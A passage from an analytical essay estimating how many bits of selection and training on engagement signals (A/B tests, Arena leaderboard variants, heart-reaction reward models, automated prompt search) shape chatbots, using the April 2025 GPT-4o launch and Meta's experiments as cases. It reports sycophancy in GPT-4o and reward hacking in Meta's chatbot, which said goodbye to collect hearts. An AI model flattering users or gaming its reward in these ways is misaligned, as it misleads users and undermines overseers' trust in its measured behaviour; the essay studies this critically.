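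These results don't carry over directly to choosing a chatbot, because Bing can adopt every feature that seems to help, while a company choosing its main model ships one variant and discards the rest. The breeder's equation gives a rough estimate for that case. With 250,000 users in total and the same true spread as before, testing five variants on 50,000 users each gains 0.28 points, ten on 25,000 each gains 0.32, and 50 on 5,000 each gains 0.27. The best number is somewhere between 10 and 20, but the differences are small and building more variants costs money.

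The point about fat tails still applies here. If one variant pressured users in a way that raised retention by five points, it would score about seven standard errors above the others, even with 5,000 users per arm. A small test is poor at detecting slight differences in manipulation, but a variant whose manipulation worked that well would almost certainly win.

### Models are not breeding animals

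An obvious objection to using the breeder's equation here is that chatbots don't breed. The equation predicts the average of the next generation from the parents a breeder selects, and it relies on assumptions about genes. *Quantitative Genetics of Genomic Imprinting* shows that it holds only without dominance, which is when the effect of one copy of a gene depends on the other copy. With dominance, a parent can owe its advantage to a pair of gene copies that is split up when it reproduces. Language models have no genes, and nothing guarantees that next year's candidates will resemble this year's winner.

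The objection is right about the next generation. In breeding, heritability measures how much of a trait is luck and also predicts how much of it passes to the offspring. Reliability measures only how much is luck, so even a perfectly reliable test doesn't show whether the next model will inherit the trait.

The calculations in this section concern only the candidate that is selected and shipped, not its offspring. The derivation of the gain used no genetics. It used only the fact that the highest of several noisy scores is partly due to luck, so it would work equally well for choosing a restaurant by its ratings.

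Apples are a closer comparison than cattle because growers multiply a good variety by grafting. Every tree is a copy of the one the breeder chose, much as every user of a chatbot gets a copy of the same weights. Apple breeders also face correlated responses, since they can measure fruit with instruments but want to please the people who eat it. *Cost and accuracy of advanced breeding trial designs in apple* calculates how selecting on instrument readings changes what tasters perceive, such as crispness and sweetness, and how the trial design affects the size of that change.

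For chatbots, the correlation between flattery and retention is the least reliable part of the calculation. Breeders can estimate correlations between traits from large numbers of related plants or animals, but a company may have only five variants, far too few for a good estimate. The correlation can also change from one pool of variants to the next. Flattery may have little to do with retention when the variants differ mainly in capability, but a lot to do with it when they are equally capable and differ mainly in tone. If flattery annoys users enough to drive them away, the correlation is negative, and selecting for retention reduces flattery.

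## How many bits a launch process applies

The five-variant test was hypothetical because companies rarely publish a full account of how they chose a chatbot. One of the best-documented cases is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI launched on April 25, 2025. OpenAI's account and the reporting of Hill and Valentino-DeVries contain enough detail to estimate how many bits of selection OpenAI applied and how many of them depended on engagement.

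### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI chose what to launch in roughly four steps:

1. Engineers tested many small changes to the training process separately and combined them. OpenAI says the candidate changes included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. It doesn't say how many changes there were or which measurements decided them, so nobody outside can count these bits.
2. Engineers built many versions with slightly different training recipes and kept a handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. If they cut 40 versions to five, this step applied three bits, none of them on engagement.
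3. An A/B test compared the handful. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred the responses of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. If the handful was five, picking HH took at most log₂ 5 = 2.3 bits, all of them on engagement.
4. OpenAI had to launch HH or keep GG, the version from late March. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI launched it anyway. A yes-or-no decision takes at most one more bit, and since OpenAI says it went ahead because of the positive signals from users, that bit counts as engagement too.

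The last two steps add up to 3.3 bits, but this slightly overstates the total. OpenAI could ship any of the five candidates or keep GG, which makes six possible outcomes and a limit of log₂ 6, or 2.6 bits. The exact number of candidates hardly matters, since the limit would be 2.0 bits with three and 3.2 bits with eight.

The real figure was probably lower. OpenAI ran the A/B test on a small number of users, so part of the result may have been luck. And if OpenAI launches nine out of ten updates that get this far, learning that it launched one more conveys only 0.15 bits.

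The launch decision may still have mattered more than its share of the bits suggests, because the Model Behavior team's objection might have stopped HH if the numbers from users had not been good.

### HH had also been trained on user feedback

OpenAI withdrew HH within days because it was so sycophantic. The company had trained HH on engagement signals as well as selecting it on engagement, and the company mostly blames the training. HH's sycophancy is therefore weak evidence that less than three bits of selection on engagement can produce a flattering chatbot.

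The update added a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams inside the company similarly concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

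OpenAI had trained on user preferences before. A Wall Street Journal article that Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* describes a method known internally as LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed people two responses side by side millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on which ones they preferred. Another printing of the article, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), quotes someone who worked on the model as calling the resulting increase in daily users a "'wow' bump", not merely a statistically significant one. This description comes from one anonymous person and includes no number, but it suggests that training on user signals had a large effect.

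This also helps explain why the A/B test didn't expose the problem. OpenAI trained the model to produce responses users would like, then tested whether users liked them. If users like flattery, a flattering model does well at both stages.

How much selection contributed to the sycophancy depends on how sycophantic the four losing candidates were, which neither OpenAI nor Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe. If all five candidates were equally sycophantic, any choice would have shipped a sycophantic model, so selection contributed nothing. If only HH was sycophantic, the A/B test raised the chance of shipping a sycophantic model from one in five to near certainty, a contribution of all 2.3 bits. If two of the five were, selection contributed log₂(5/2), or 1.3 bits.

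There is some reason to think that HH's sycophancy came mostly from training rather than from the A/B test. Choosing among five candidates can make a rare kind of model at most five times as likely to ship, so if OpenAI's usual training hardly ever produced a model as flattering as HH, OpenAI would hardly ever have shipped one, even with the A/B test. HH's sycophancy was also blatant. When a user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea "has potential". In the five-variant example, selection shifted the user-influencing trait by only about half a standard deviation, which users would be unlikely to notice unless the candidates varied widely.

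But training and selection may not have been separate causes. The candidates had slightly different training recipes, and if some gave more weight to thumbs-up data, an A/B test on user preference would tend to pick one of those. In that case, selection would have determined how hard OpenAI trained on engagement. It isn't clear from the public accounts whether the recipes differed in this way.

The April launch is good evidence that an A/B test can favor a sycophantic model and that a company may trust the result over its own experts. However, it provides little evidence about how selection would affect candidates that had not been trained on engagement.

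### How many bits a year

One launch applies few bits, but chatbots change often. OpenAI reported making five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. If each update involved choosing among five candidates and the current model, the five launches together applied at most 13 bits, enough to pick one chatbot out of about 7,800. If OpenAI decided some of those launches on grounds other than engagement, fewer of those bits selected for engagement.

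The small changes that went into each update could add many more bits. Each yes-or-no decision about a change applies up to one bit, so if each update involved 20 such decisions (an invented number), the year's total would rise by up to 100 bits. The selection on engagement could therefore range from almost none to more than a hundred bits, depending on numbers and criteria that OpenAI hasn't published.

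Testing changes separately is also a much cheaper way to apply selection than testing finished candidates. Suppose a team has 20 possible changes whose effects on retention simply add up:

- It can test each change by itself and keep those that help. This takes 20 tests and applies up to 20 bits.
- It can build 20 finished models, each with a random selection of the changes, and keep the best one. This also takes 20 tests but applies only 4.3 bits.

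The first method raises retention nearly twice as much if the effects of the changes follow a bell curve centered on zero and the tests measure them exactly. Noise reduces this advantage because a single change's effect is harder to detect than the difference between two whole models.

The assumption that effects add up can also fail. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change in the April update had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. A team that tests changes only separately can therefore apply many bits of selection without measuring the behavior of the model it ships.

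The bits are easier to count for Ash, a mental-health chatbot, because Zhu and colleagues published the procedure for its eight rounds of prompt selection. Each round chose among at most four prompts by next-day return visits, which is at most two bits, so the eight rounds applied at most 16 bits. A small company therefore applied about as much selection on engagement in eight prompt tests as OpenAI could have applied in five major launches, not counting the separate changes. Each test took about 48 hours, so running them back to back for a year would allow up to 365 bits, although drafting and expert review would slow this down.

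OpenAI changes prompts too. Its *Model Release Notes* list a January 22, 2026 update to the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant, made through the system prompt, and a February 10 update to the same model's style. OpenAI then said that GPT-5.3 Instant "directly reflects user feedback" on problems that benchmarks often miss. That could mean that OpenAI used feedback to help choose between candidates, that it trained on the feedback, or simply that staff read complaints and fixed the problems.

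Companies disclose little about how many tests they run. Statsig, which sells A/B testing software, quotes OpenAI's head of data engineering as saying that its tools helped OpenAI scale to "hundreds of experiments across hundreds of millions of users". OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it was buying Statsig (*Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig*). In its review of 2025, Statsig also names Character AI, a maker of role-playing chatbots, among the companies it works with that want to connect their models' behavior to value for customers.

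Hundreds of experiments could mean hundreds of bits, but many of them don't affect how the chatbot talks. *OpenAI Testing Web Results, See More & Other Search Results Formats* (Schwartz, November 2026) describes OpenAI testing a page of web-only search results and a button for seeing more of an answer. Choosing between two buttons can raise return visits without making the model more flattering. A useful disclosure would give the number of tests that compared models or prompts, how many options each test had, and the metric used to choose among them.

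### Meta's 27 variants on a public leaderboard

A company can also let the public compare its candidates. On Chatbot Arena, a website later renamed LM Arena and then Arena, visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into a score for each model. A model that leads another by 100 points is expected to win about 64% of the votes between them, ignoring ties.

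*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from about two million of these contests. It found that Meta tested 27 private variants shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, and that Google tested ten in the first three months of 2025. Meta also tested 16 variants on a separate leaderboard for models that process images. Developers could keep the scores of private variants secret and publish only the best.

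Choosing one of 27 variants takes at most 4.75 bits, about twice as many as choosing HH from five. If Meta chose purely by the votes and the scores were exact, the winner would lead the average variant by about two standard deviations. Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private scores, so nobody outside Meta knows how closely it followed them.

The choice also may not have determined what most people used. The news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* says that the version of Llama 4 Maverick that reached second place may have differed from the one available to users, because Meta had "optimized for conversationality" in the leaderboard version. If so, some of the selection affected Meta's reputation more than the model people used.

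Singh and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI company Cohere, measured how much testing extra variants can raise a score. They submitted the same checkpoint of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models ranked between them. They also submitted two variants of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

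The 17-point gap between the identical copies must be noise. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, and if those margins are 95% intervals, the gap is 1.1 standard errors. Publishing the better of two scores would overstate the model's quality by about six points on average, and publishing the best of 27 would overstate it by about 21. The 38-point gap between the two larger variants is about 2.2 standard errors, so it probably reflects some real difference.

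The size of the effect for a company that tests many variants is less clear. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues found that the best score rose with the number of variants, but their paper gives inconsistent figures for the rise, about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena, which runs the website, replied in *Our response* that the simulated gain depends on how much variants are assumed to differ, and that the researchers chose this amount arbitrarily. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which fades as new people vote on the published model.

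These estimates partly measure different things. Arena's figure is for the winner's curse, the part of the lead that comes from luck, which new votes remove. But if the variants really differ, the company also gets a model that people prefer, and that part of the lead remains after new votes. Suppose the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 15 points and each measurement has a standard error of 11. The winner will appear to lead the average variant by about 37 points, of which about 24 are real. It would win about 53% of votes against the average variant.

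Arena regards this real improvement as a benefit, since the site helps developers find their best models. In a post on X quoted by The Decoder, Arena wrote that helping models "optimize for millions of people's preferences" was "a positive thing". It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. That makes the leaderboard more accurate but doesn't reduce the selection, because the developer still releases the same model.

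Whether the selection is good or bad depends on what voters reward. According to the article that Low reposted, early versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained heavily on user signals showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning. But an anonymous version did far better than expected on the leaderboard. Voters evidently liked something those tests didn't measure, perhaps clarity, warmth or flattery.

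A leaderboard result can also influence which model a company releases. Singh and colleagues say that developers commonly finish with several candidates, each better at different tasks, and that a clear lead on the leaderboard can decide between them. The tests also give developers data to train on. When Singh and colleagues went from one variant to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. As with HH, developers could therefore use the same votes for both selection and training.

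### Screening candidates without users

A/B tests and leaderboards need people to try each candidate. An offline score, such as the one Meta uses to predict return visits, can compare far more candidates and so raise the number of bits.

Han and colleagues built such a score at Meta from heart reactions. Their reward model estimates the probability that a response will get a heart, and they averaged its predictions over each candidate's answers to 10,000 fixed prompts. Across ten successive versions of Meta's chatbot, these averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in heart reactions that A/B tests had measured.

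A correlation of 0.95 would make screening almost as good as knowing each candidate's real rate of hearts. By the breeder's equation, screening 100 candidates and choosing the best would gain 2.4 standard deviations, compared with 2.5 if the real rates were known and 1.16 for a perfect A/B test of five candidates.

A company could also combine the two methods, using the reward model to cut 100 candidates to five and an A/B test to pick one. This would apply up to 6.6 bits on engagement, compared with 2.3 from the A/B test alone, and the test would need no more users. In April 2025, OpenAI used tests of intelligence and safety to cut its candidates to a handful. The total number of bits might be the same in both cases, but far more of them would favor engagement if a company screened with a score like Meta's.

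Ten versions are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, and its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8 to 0.99. The correlation would also be lower among similar candidates. If their predicted scores varied only a fifth as much as those of the ten versions, and the prediction errors stayed the same size, it would fall from 0.95 to about 0.52. Screening a hundred near-copies would then gain about 1.3 standard deviations, and each standard deviation would be much smaller than among the ten versions.

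Meta also hadn't directly optimized the ten versions for hearts. Once a company trains candidates on the same reward model that scores them, some may score well by exploiting its mistakes, and the score then predicts users' behavior less accurately.

Han and colleagues suggest using the score as a release gate that blocks any candidate expected to reduce heart reactions. A gate that blocks a tenth of the candidates applies 0.15 bits, much less than ranking all the candidates and shipping the top one.

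Even a lenient gate can reject models for the wrong reason. Users rarely give hearts to refusals, so the reward model sometimes gives correct refusals low scores. A candidate that became better at refusing dangerous requests might therefore fail. Han and colleagues warn that using the score alone would give too much weight to a positive tone, and they recommend combining it with checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction following and safety.

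### Automated search for prompts

Building a hundred candidate models is expensive, but writing a hundred system prompts is cheap, and a language model can write them. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a program that does this without changing the model's weights. It repeats the following steps:

1. It picks a prompt from a pool that at first contains only one.
2. It runs the model with that prompt on a few tasks, and collects the answers, scores and any written feedback.
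3. A language model reads these records, works out what went wrong and writes a revised prompt.
4. If the revised prompt scores higher on the same tasks, it joins the pool and the program scores it on a larger validation set.

When the budget runs out, the program returns the prompt with the best average score on the validation set.

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six sets of tasks, including mathematics, following instructions and answering questions from several documents. GEPA raised the average score of a small model, Qwen3 8B, from 45.2% to 54.9%. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that adjusts the model's weights, reached 48.9%. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts (scored attempts at a task) per task set, while GEPA used about 3,900 on average. GRPO did better on one set of competition mathematics problems.

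GEPA is largely selection, in the sense that it used most of its rollouts on the validation set, whose scores served only to choose between prompts. A search that writes 50 revised prompts makes one yes-or-no decision about whether to keep each, 50 in all, then picks one from a pool of at most 51. These choices apply at most about 56 bits, many times more than the choice of HH.

But the bit count leaves out the information the language model gets from the records. A selection step shows only that one prompt beat another, while a written error message can specify exactly what to change. The revised prompts are therefore better than random variations, so counting only the choices between them understates how far the process can move the chatbot. The same is true of Ash, whose new prompts came from AI agents that had analyzed recent conversations.

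When choosing which prompt to revise, GEPA favors those that do best on at least one task, even if their average is lower. On four of the task sets, this raised the average score by 12.4 percentage points, compared with 6.1 when the program always revised the prompt with the best average. The second method tended to get stuck on small variations of one idea.

These experiments scored tasks on correctness or quality, not engagement, but the search optimizes whatever score it is given. In one test, Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score so that GEPA searched for prompts that made a model worse at mathematics but still contained everything needed to solve the problems. The prompt it found included irrelevant facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, and cut the share of correct answers from 76% to 10%.

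A company could run the same search on a reward model that predicts hearts or return visits. It could compare hundreds of prompts without showing any of them to users, then run an A/B test on the best few. The winning prompt might also still work after the company replaces the model it was written for. Prompts that GEPA developed for Qwen3 8B, used unchanged, raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini, a stronger model from another company, by nine percentage points.

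## How much information training on engagement signals carries

Choosing HH from five candidates took at most 2.3 bits, and a long automated search for prompts takes a few dozen bits. Training a model's weights on engagement signals uses far more feedback, because the software scores huge numbers of responses instead of a handful of finished models. This feedback can also be counted in bits, but the number of bits is a poor measure of how much the chatbot changes.

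### One bit per response

Most reinforcement learning for language models uses policy gradients, which work like this:

1. The model writes a complete response, called an episode.
2. A reward signal scores it, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The software subtracts the average score of the model's other responses to the same prompt. The result is the advantage, which is positive if this response did better than usual.
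4. The software calculates how every weight would have to change to make this exact response more likely, and multiplies those changes by the advantage. A good response becomes more likely and a bad one less likely.

The changes in step 4 can involve billions of numbers, but the software could calculate them from just the model and what it wrote. Only the advantage depends on the reward, and it is a single number.

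*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study by the AI company Thinking Machines of how many numbers fine-tuning has to adjust, derives a limit on how much information an update can contain about the reward. It uses the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a message can't add information about its source. An update therefore can't contain more information about the reward than the advantage does, which is at most log₂ B bits if the advantage can take B distinguishable values. For a right-or-wrong reward, the limit is about one bit per episode, however long the response or large the model.

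In one of the company's experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. Those roughly 320,000 attempts provided at most one bit of information each, or about 40 kilobytes in total. This limit suggests that such training shouldn't need billions of adjustable numbers. In the experiments, adjusting about 3 million added numbers worked as well as adjusting all 8 billion weights.

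A yes-or-no reward carries at most one bit, and only when both outcomes are equally likely. If one response in ten succeeds, the average is 0.47 bits. If one in a thousand succeeds, it is 0.011 bits, and a model that never succeeds learns nothing. Thinking Machines notes that the limit may apply only to policy gradients. A model trained to predict what happens during an episode, for instance, might learn much more from each one.

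Denser rewards also carry more information. In Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a teacher model grades every token (a word or part of a word) in a student model's response, so the number of bits grows with the length of the response. The company first trained a model on mathematics with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used it as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original model. The copy matched the teacher in fewer than ten steps.

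This comparison overstates the advantage of the denser reward, because the teacher had already learned its strategy through reinforcement learning. A company that wants more engagement has no teacher already trained to produce what users will like, so it has to build one from their reactions.

### Meta's training run on heart reactions

Meta built such a grader, and Han and colleagues published enough numbers to count the bits of information involved. They wanted a chatbot whose messages would get more heart reactions.

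The team first trained a reward model on 1 million chatbot responses, each with up to ten turns of the preceding conversation and a label showing whether the user had given it a heart. Users gave hearts to only 0.1% of responses, so a representative sample would have included about a thousand with hearts. The team raised their share to 10% of the data. Given one response with a heart and one without, the reward model scored the one with a heart higher 85% of the time.

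The team then trained a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights on three rewards: predicted hearts, helpfulness as judged by paid annotators, and safety. Each reward had its own set of prompts. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote four responses, a reward model picked the best, and training adjusted the chatbot's weights to make that response more likely. This is best-of-n selection used to produce training examples. The run took about 10,000 steps with 128 examples per step. A KL penalty limited how far the chatbot could drift from its starting point.

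Han and colleagues trained three versions that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. In all three, the weight was 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart reactions in the A/B test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
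| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users gave more hearts to both trained versions, but both scored worse on helpfulness and safety. Their tone became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, although response length barely changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was bad at distinguishing true statements from false ones, so Han and colleagues considered it useful only for improving tone and style.

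The aggressive version also overused farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give a heart to a friendly message at the end of a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye even when the conversation wasn't ending. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said goodbye after each message. This is reward hacking, which means raising a reward without achieving what the reward was supposed to measure.

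Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, found HH too eager to keep conversations going. Training on engagement signals can therefore make a chatbot more or less inclined to prolong conversations, depending on the signal. For example, training on conversation length would be unlikely to produce a chatbot that keeps saying goodbye.

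### Counting the bits in Meta's run

If 10% of labels are hearts, each label carries on average:

−0.1 × log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 = 0.469 bits

A million labels therefore hold at most about 469,000 bits. The choice of one of the three finished versions carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits. By this count, the labels hold about 300,000 times as much information as the choice.

The labels probably carried much less useful information. Whether someone gives a heart depends partly on their mood and on whether they know the feature exists. If the reward model's scores follow a bell curve both for responses with hearts and for those without, its 85% accuracy means it removes only about a quarter of the uncertainty about which responses in this dataset got a heart. If the team reached 10% partly by repeating the same hearts, the copies added no information.

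The training run involved more bits than the labels. If each of the 128 examples in a step came from one choice among four responses, the run made 1.28 million choices of up to two bits each, for a total of up to 2.56 million bits. Some of these choices were about helpfulness and safety, but even without those, a company could exceed 469,000 bits by training for longer.

Those additional bits contain no new information about users. The chatbot learned about hearts only through the reward model, and by the data processing inequality, the reward model can't pass on more information about users' reactions than its labels contained. Further training still moves the chatbot toward responses the reward model scores highly, including where those scores are wrong.

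The moderate and aggressive versions used the same reward model, and so the same labels, which carried at most 469,000 bits. Yet hearts rose nearly three times as much in the aggressive version, and helpfulness fell more than three times as much. The labels limit how much the model can learn about what users like, but how far training moves the model depends on other settings, such as the weight on the reward and the number of steps.

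The 1.6-bit choice among the three versions also has a larger effect than its size suggests. Shipping the aggressive version would yield about 14% more hearts than shipping one of the three at random, because training had already optimized the versions for hearts to different degrees. Choosing by hearts alone would favor the version with the most farewells, but Han and colleagues thought the moderate version struck a better balance.

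### A large change in 26 bytes

Very few bits can change a model's behavior a great deal. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) froze all of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's weights, about 7.6 billion, and added 13 adjustable numbers. Each number scales a fixed, partly random pattern of changes to weights throughout the model. The researchers then trained those numbers with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset.

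The change that raised accuracy from 76% to 91% consists of 13 numbers of 16 bits each, which is 208 bits, or 26 bytes. That is slightly shorter than the 28-character prompt line "Try to match the user's vibe".

Some of the 15-point gain may come from how the test was set up. Another table in the paper, which takes its baselines from earlier work, lists the same untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K, which would make the gain less than four points. But the 13-number version also improved on harder tests. After training on more difficult problems, it averaged 50.1% across six sets of mathematics problems, compared with 40.3% for the untrained model and 55.2% when all the weights were trained.

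Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. In line with this, larger models generally needed fewer adjustable numbers to get most of the benefit. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many as Llama models, perhaps because their earlier training data included similar problems.

The same could be true of flattery or guilt-tripping, which language models have already learned from human writing, so making a chatbot flatter more often might take very few bits. But Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics and warn that their results may not carry over to other fields.

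Finding a good setting of the dials is much harder than writing it down. Thirteen 16-bit numbers have 2²⁰⁸, or about 4 × 10⁶², possible settings. Many of them may work well, so a blind search wouldn't have to find a particular one. But a company that built five versions with random settings and kept the best could reach 91% only if one of the five already did.

Reinforcement learning found good values for 13 parameters after about 90,000 attempts at problems (7,500 problems, four attempts at each, and three passes through the set). Those attempts provided at most 90,000 bits of feedback, far fewer than the number of possible combinations of values. This was enough because, for each attempt, the software calculated which direction to change each parameter to make that answer more likely. Comparing the scores of finished versions shows which one did better, but not which direction to change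 any parameter.

Real candidates come from training recipes rather than random settings. Those recipes may often produce a flattering chatbot, and then a few bits of selection can be enough to ship one.

### Are a few well-aimed bits enough?

Toby Ord argues in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that reinforcement learning (RL) gives a model very little information for the computing power it uses. During pre-training, a model predicts the next token of a text and then sees the right answer, which gives it up to 16 bits per token early on and about three bits for most of training. When RL trains a model to reason, the model may write more than 10,000 tokens before finding out whether its answer was right, so it gets less than 0.0001 bits per token. Some tasks take a million tokens. Ord puts the overall gap at a factor of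 1,000 to 1,000,000.

Chatbot messages are shorter, but raw heart reactions to them provide about as little information. If a message has a 0.1% chance of getting a heart, observing whether it gets one provides 0.011 bits on average, or about 0.00004 bits per token for a 300-token message. This is one reason to train a reward model, which can score every response.

Ord points out that these figures are upper limits, that partial credit could raise them, and that some bits are more useful than others. Learning whether you completed a task is nearly always useful, but the exact wording of a hasty forum comment is of little use. Ord's best guess is that RL can teach a narrow skill very well but won't give models the broad abilities that pre-training did.

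The AI researcher Beren Millidge builds on the point about valuable bits in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). Millidge at first agreed with Ord's reasoning but found it hard to square with how well RL works, sometimes producing large gains in only ten steps. Training a model to imitate its own successful answers token by token provides many more bits but works less well.

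Millidge's explanation is that most of the bits in pre-training have little to do with the task. They help the model predict every word of a text, including words that don't affect whether an answer is right. A reward provides few bits, but all of them are about whether the model succeeded at the task.

The experiment by Morris and colleagues fits this explanation. With the same 13 numbers, the model reached 83% on GSM8K when trained to imitate written solutions, compared with 91% when trained with reinforcement learning. Imitation has to fit all the details of a solution, whether or not they matter. Over many attempts at the same problems, reinforcement learning reinforces whatever tends to go with a correct answer, while the other details average out. But this isn't a clean test of Millidge's idea, because the solutions weren't the model's own, so some of the difference may come from their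 unfamiliar style.

Ord and Millidge agree more than their titles suggest. Millidge accepts that RL works only if the model is already close to the desired behavior, and that RL couldn't teach a model language from scratch. They differ mainly in emphasis. Ord is more concerned about what a shortage of bits will prevent, while Millidge is more impressed by what a few good bits can do.

Millidge's point seems more important for engagement. A chatbot doesn't need broad new abilities to flatter people more. It only has to use an ability it already has more often. Limited information in the training signal would therefore do little to prevent training from making a chatbot more flattering.

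Millidge also assumes that the reward measures exactly what people want, but hearts did not. When the reward differs from what people want, the same precision helps the model exploit the difference. The reward model had correctly learned that goodbyes tend to get hearts, so training produced more goodbyes, including some when nobody was leaving.

### How much reward a given distance buys

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), a paper from OpenAI, compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n selection by how far each moves a model, measured in KL divergence. This might seem a better way to compare training with selection than counting information, but the paper studied selection among a model's responses, not among finished models.

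"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a large reward model in place of human raters, because collecting enough human ratings would have been expensive. The paper treated the scores of this "gold" model as the true goal. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the study trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of them. The study then optimized a chatbot's responses against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

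At first both scores rose. Then the proxy score kept rising while the gold score fell, which is called overoptimization. With d as the square root of the KL divergence in nats, these formulas fit the gold score:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. Their values depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or 4 nats, which is equivalent to picking the best of about 148 responses. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

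Gao and colleagues blame most of the decline on the proxy failing on responses unlike those it was trained on, because noise alone can't explain it. If the proxy's errors were only bell-shaped noise around the true score, the reliability rule for A/B tests would apply, and optimizing harder would bring smaller gains than the proxy predicted but never lower the true score. Meta's reward model had a similar weakness, since goodbyes were a good sign in ordinary conversations but became a bad one when the chatbot started producing them everywhere.

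Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, and more to overoptimize. Best-of-n stays close to the original model because it only selects from that model's outputs. In reinforcement learning, each step builds on the last, so changes accumulate, including ones unrelated to the reward. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence shouldn't be used to compare the amount of optimization across methods. When they compared the methods at the same proxy score, the results looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

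This is another reason not to rank selection and training by a single number. Two methods can change a model by the same amount but improve it by different amounts. Similarly, the two versions Meta trained on the same labels changed by different amounts.

Gao and colleagues also found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Above that, more data raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization. In one check, training a reward model on the same data four times did not change the gold score, while using four times as much data improved it substantially.

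Fresh labels can help during training too. Suppose a company covers the same total distance d in k rounds and trains a new reward model before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each round contributes (d/k) × (α − β × ln(d/k)). Together, the k rounds give the original score plus β × d × ln k. Gao and colleagues derived this gain from their formula without testing it, and expected it to stop growing once the rounds became too short. Their result suggests that a company that collects new reactions after every launch could train harder on engagement before its reward model stops being useful.

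In later theoretical work, Aminian and colleagues note that under certain conditions, best-of-n comes close to the ideal solution of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) derives a formula for the KL divergence per token that remains between the two when responses are very long and each token depends on earlier ones. The inefficiency that Gao and colleagues measured therefore seems to come from the practical training algorithm, which had no KL penalty in most of their experiments, and needn't apply to every way of training on a reward.

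The harm from a reward model's errors also depends on which responses it scores wrongly. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) analyzes proxies that score only some responses wrongly. If the proxy is wrong about the best responses, results can look fine at first and then collapse as the KL divergence grows. If it ranks the best responses correctly, errors on the rest do little harm. A reward model for hearts could therefore predict most reactions well and still be a bad guide for hard training if it overrates a few kinds of response, such as goodbyes.

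*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats how far optimization moves a model and how much preference data supports its reward as separate budgets. Earlier studies often took the reward model as given and didn't examine how far its training data justified moving the model. In Meta's experiment, the company tripled the weight on hearts but kept the same labels, so it increased the optimization pressure without learning anything more about its users.

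## Why retention is mostly used to choose models and not to train them

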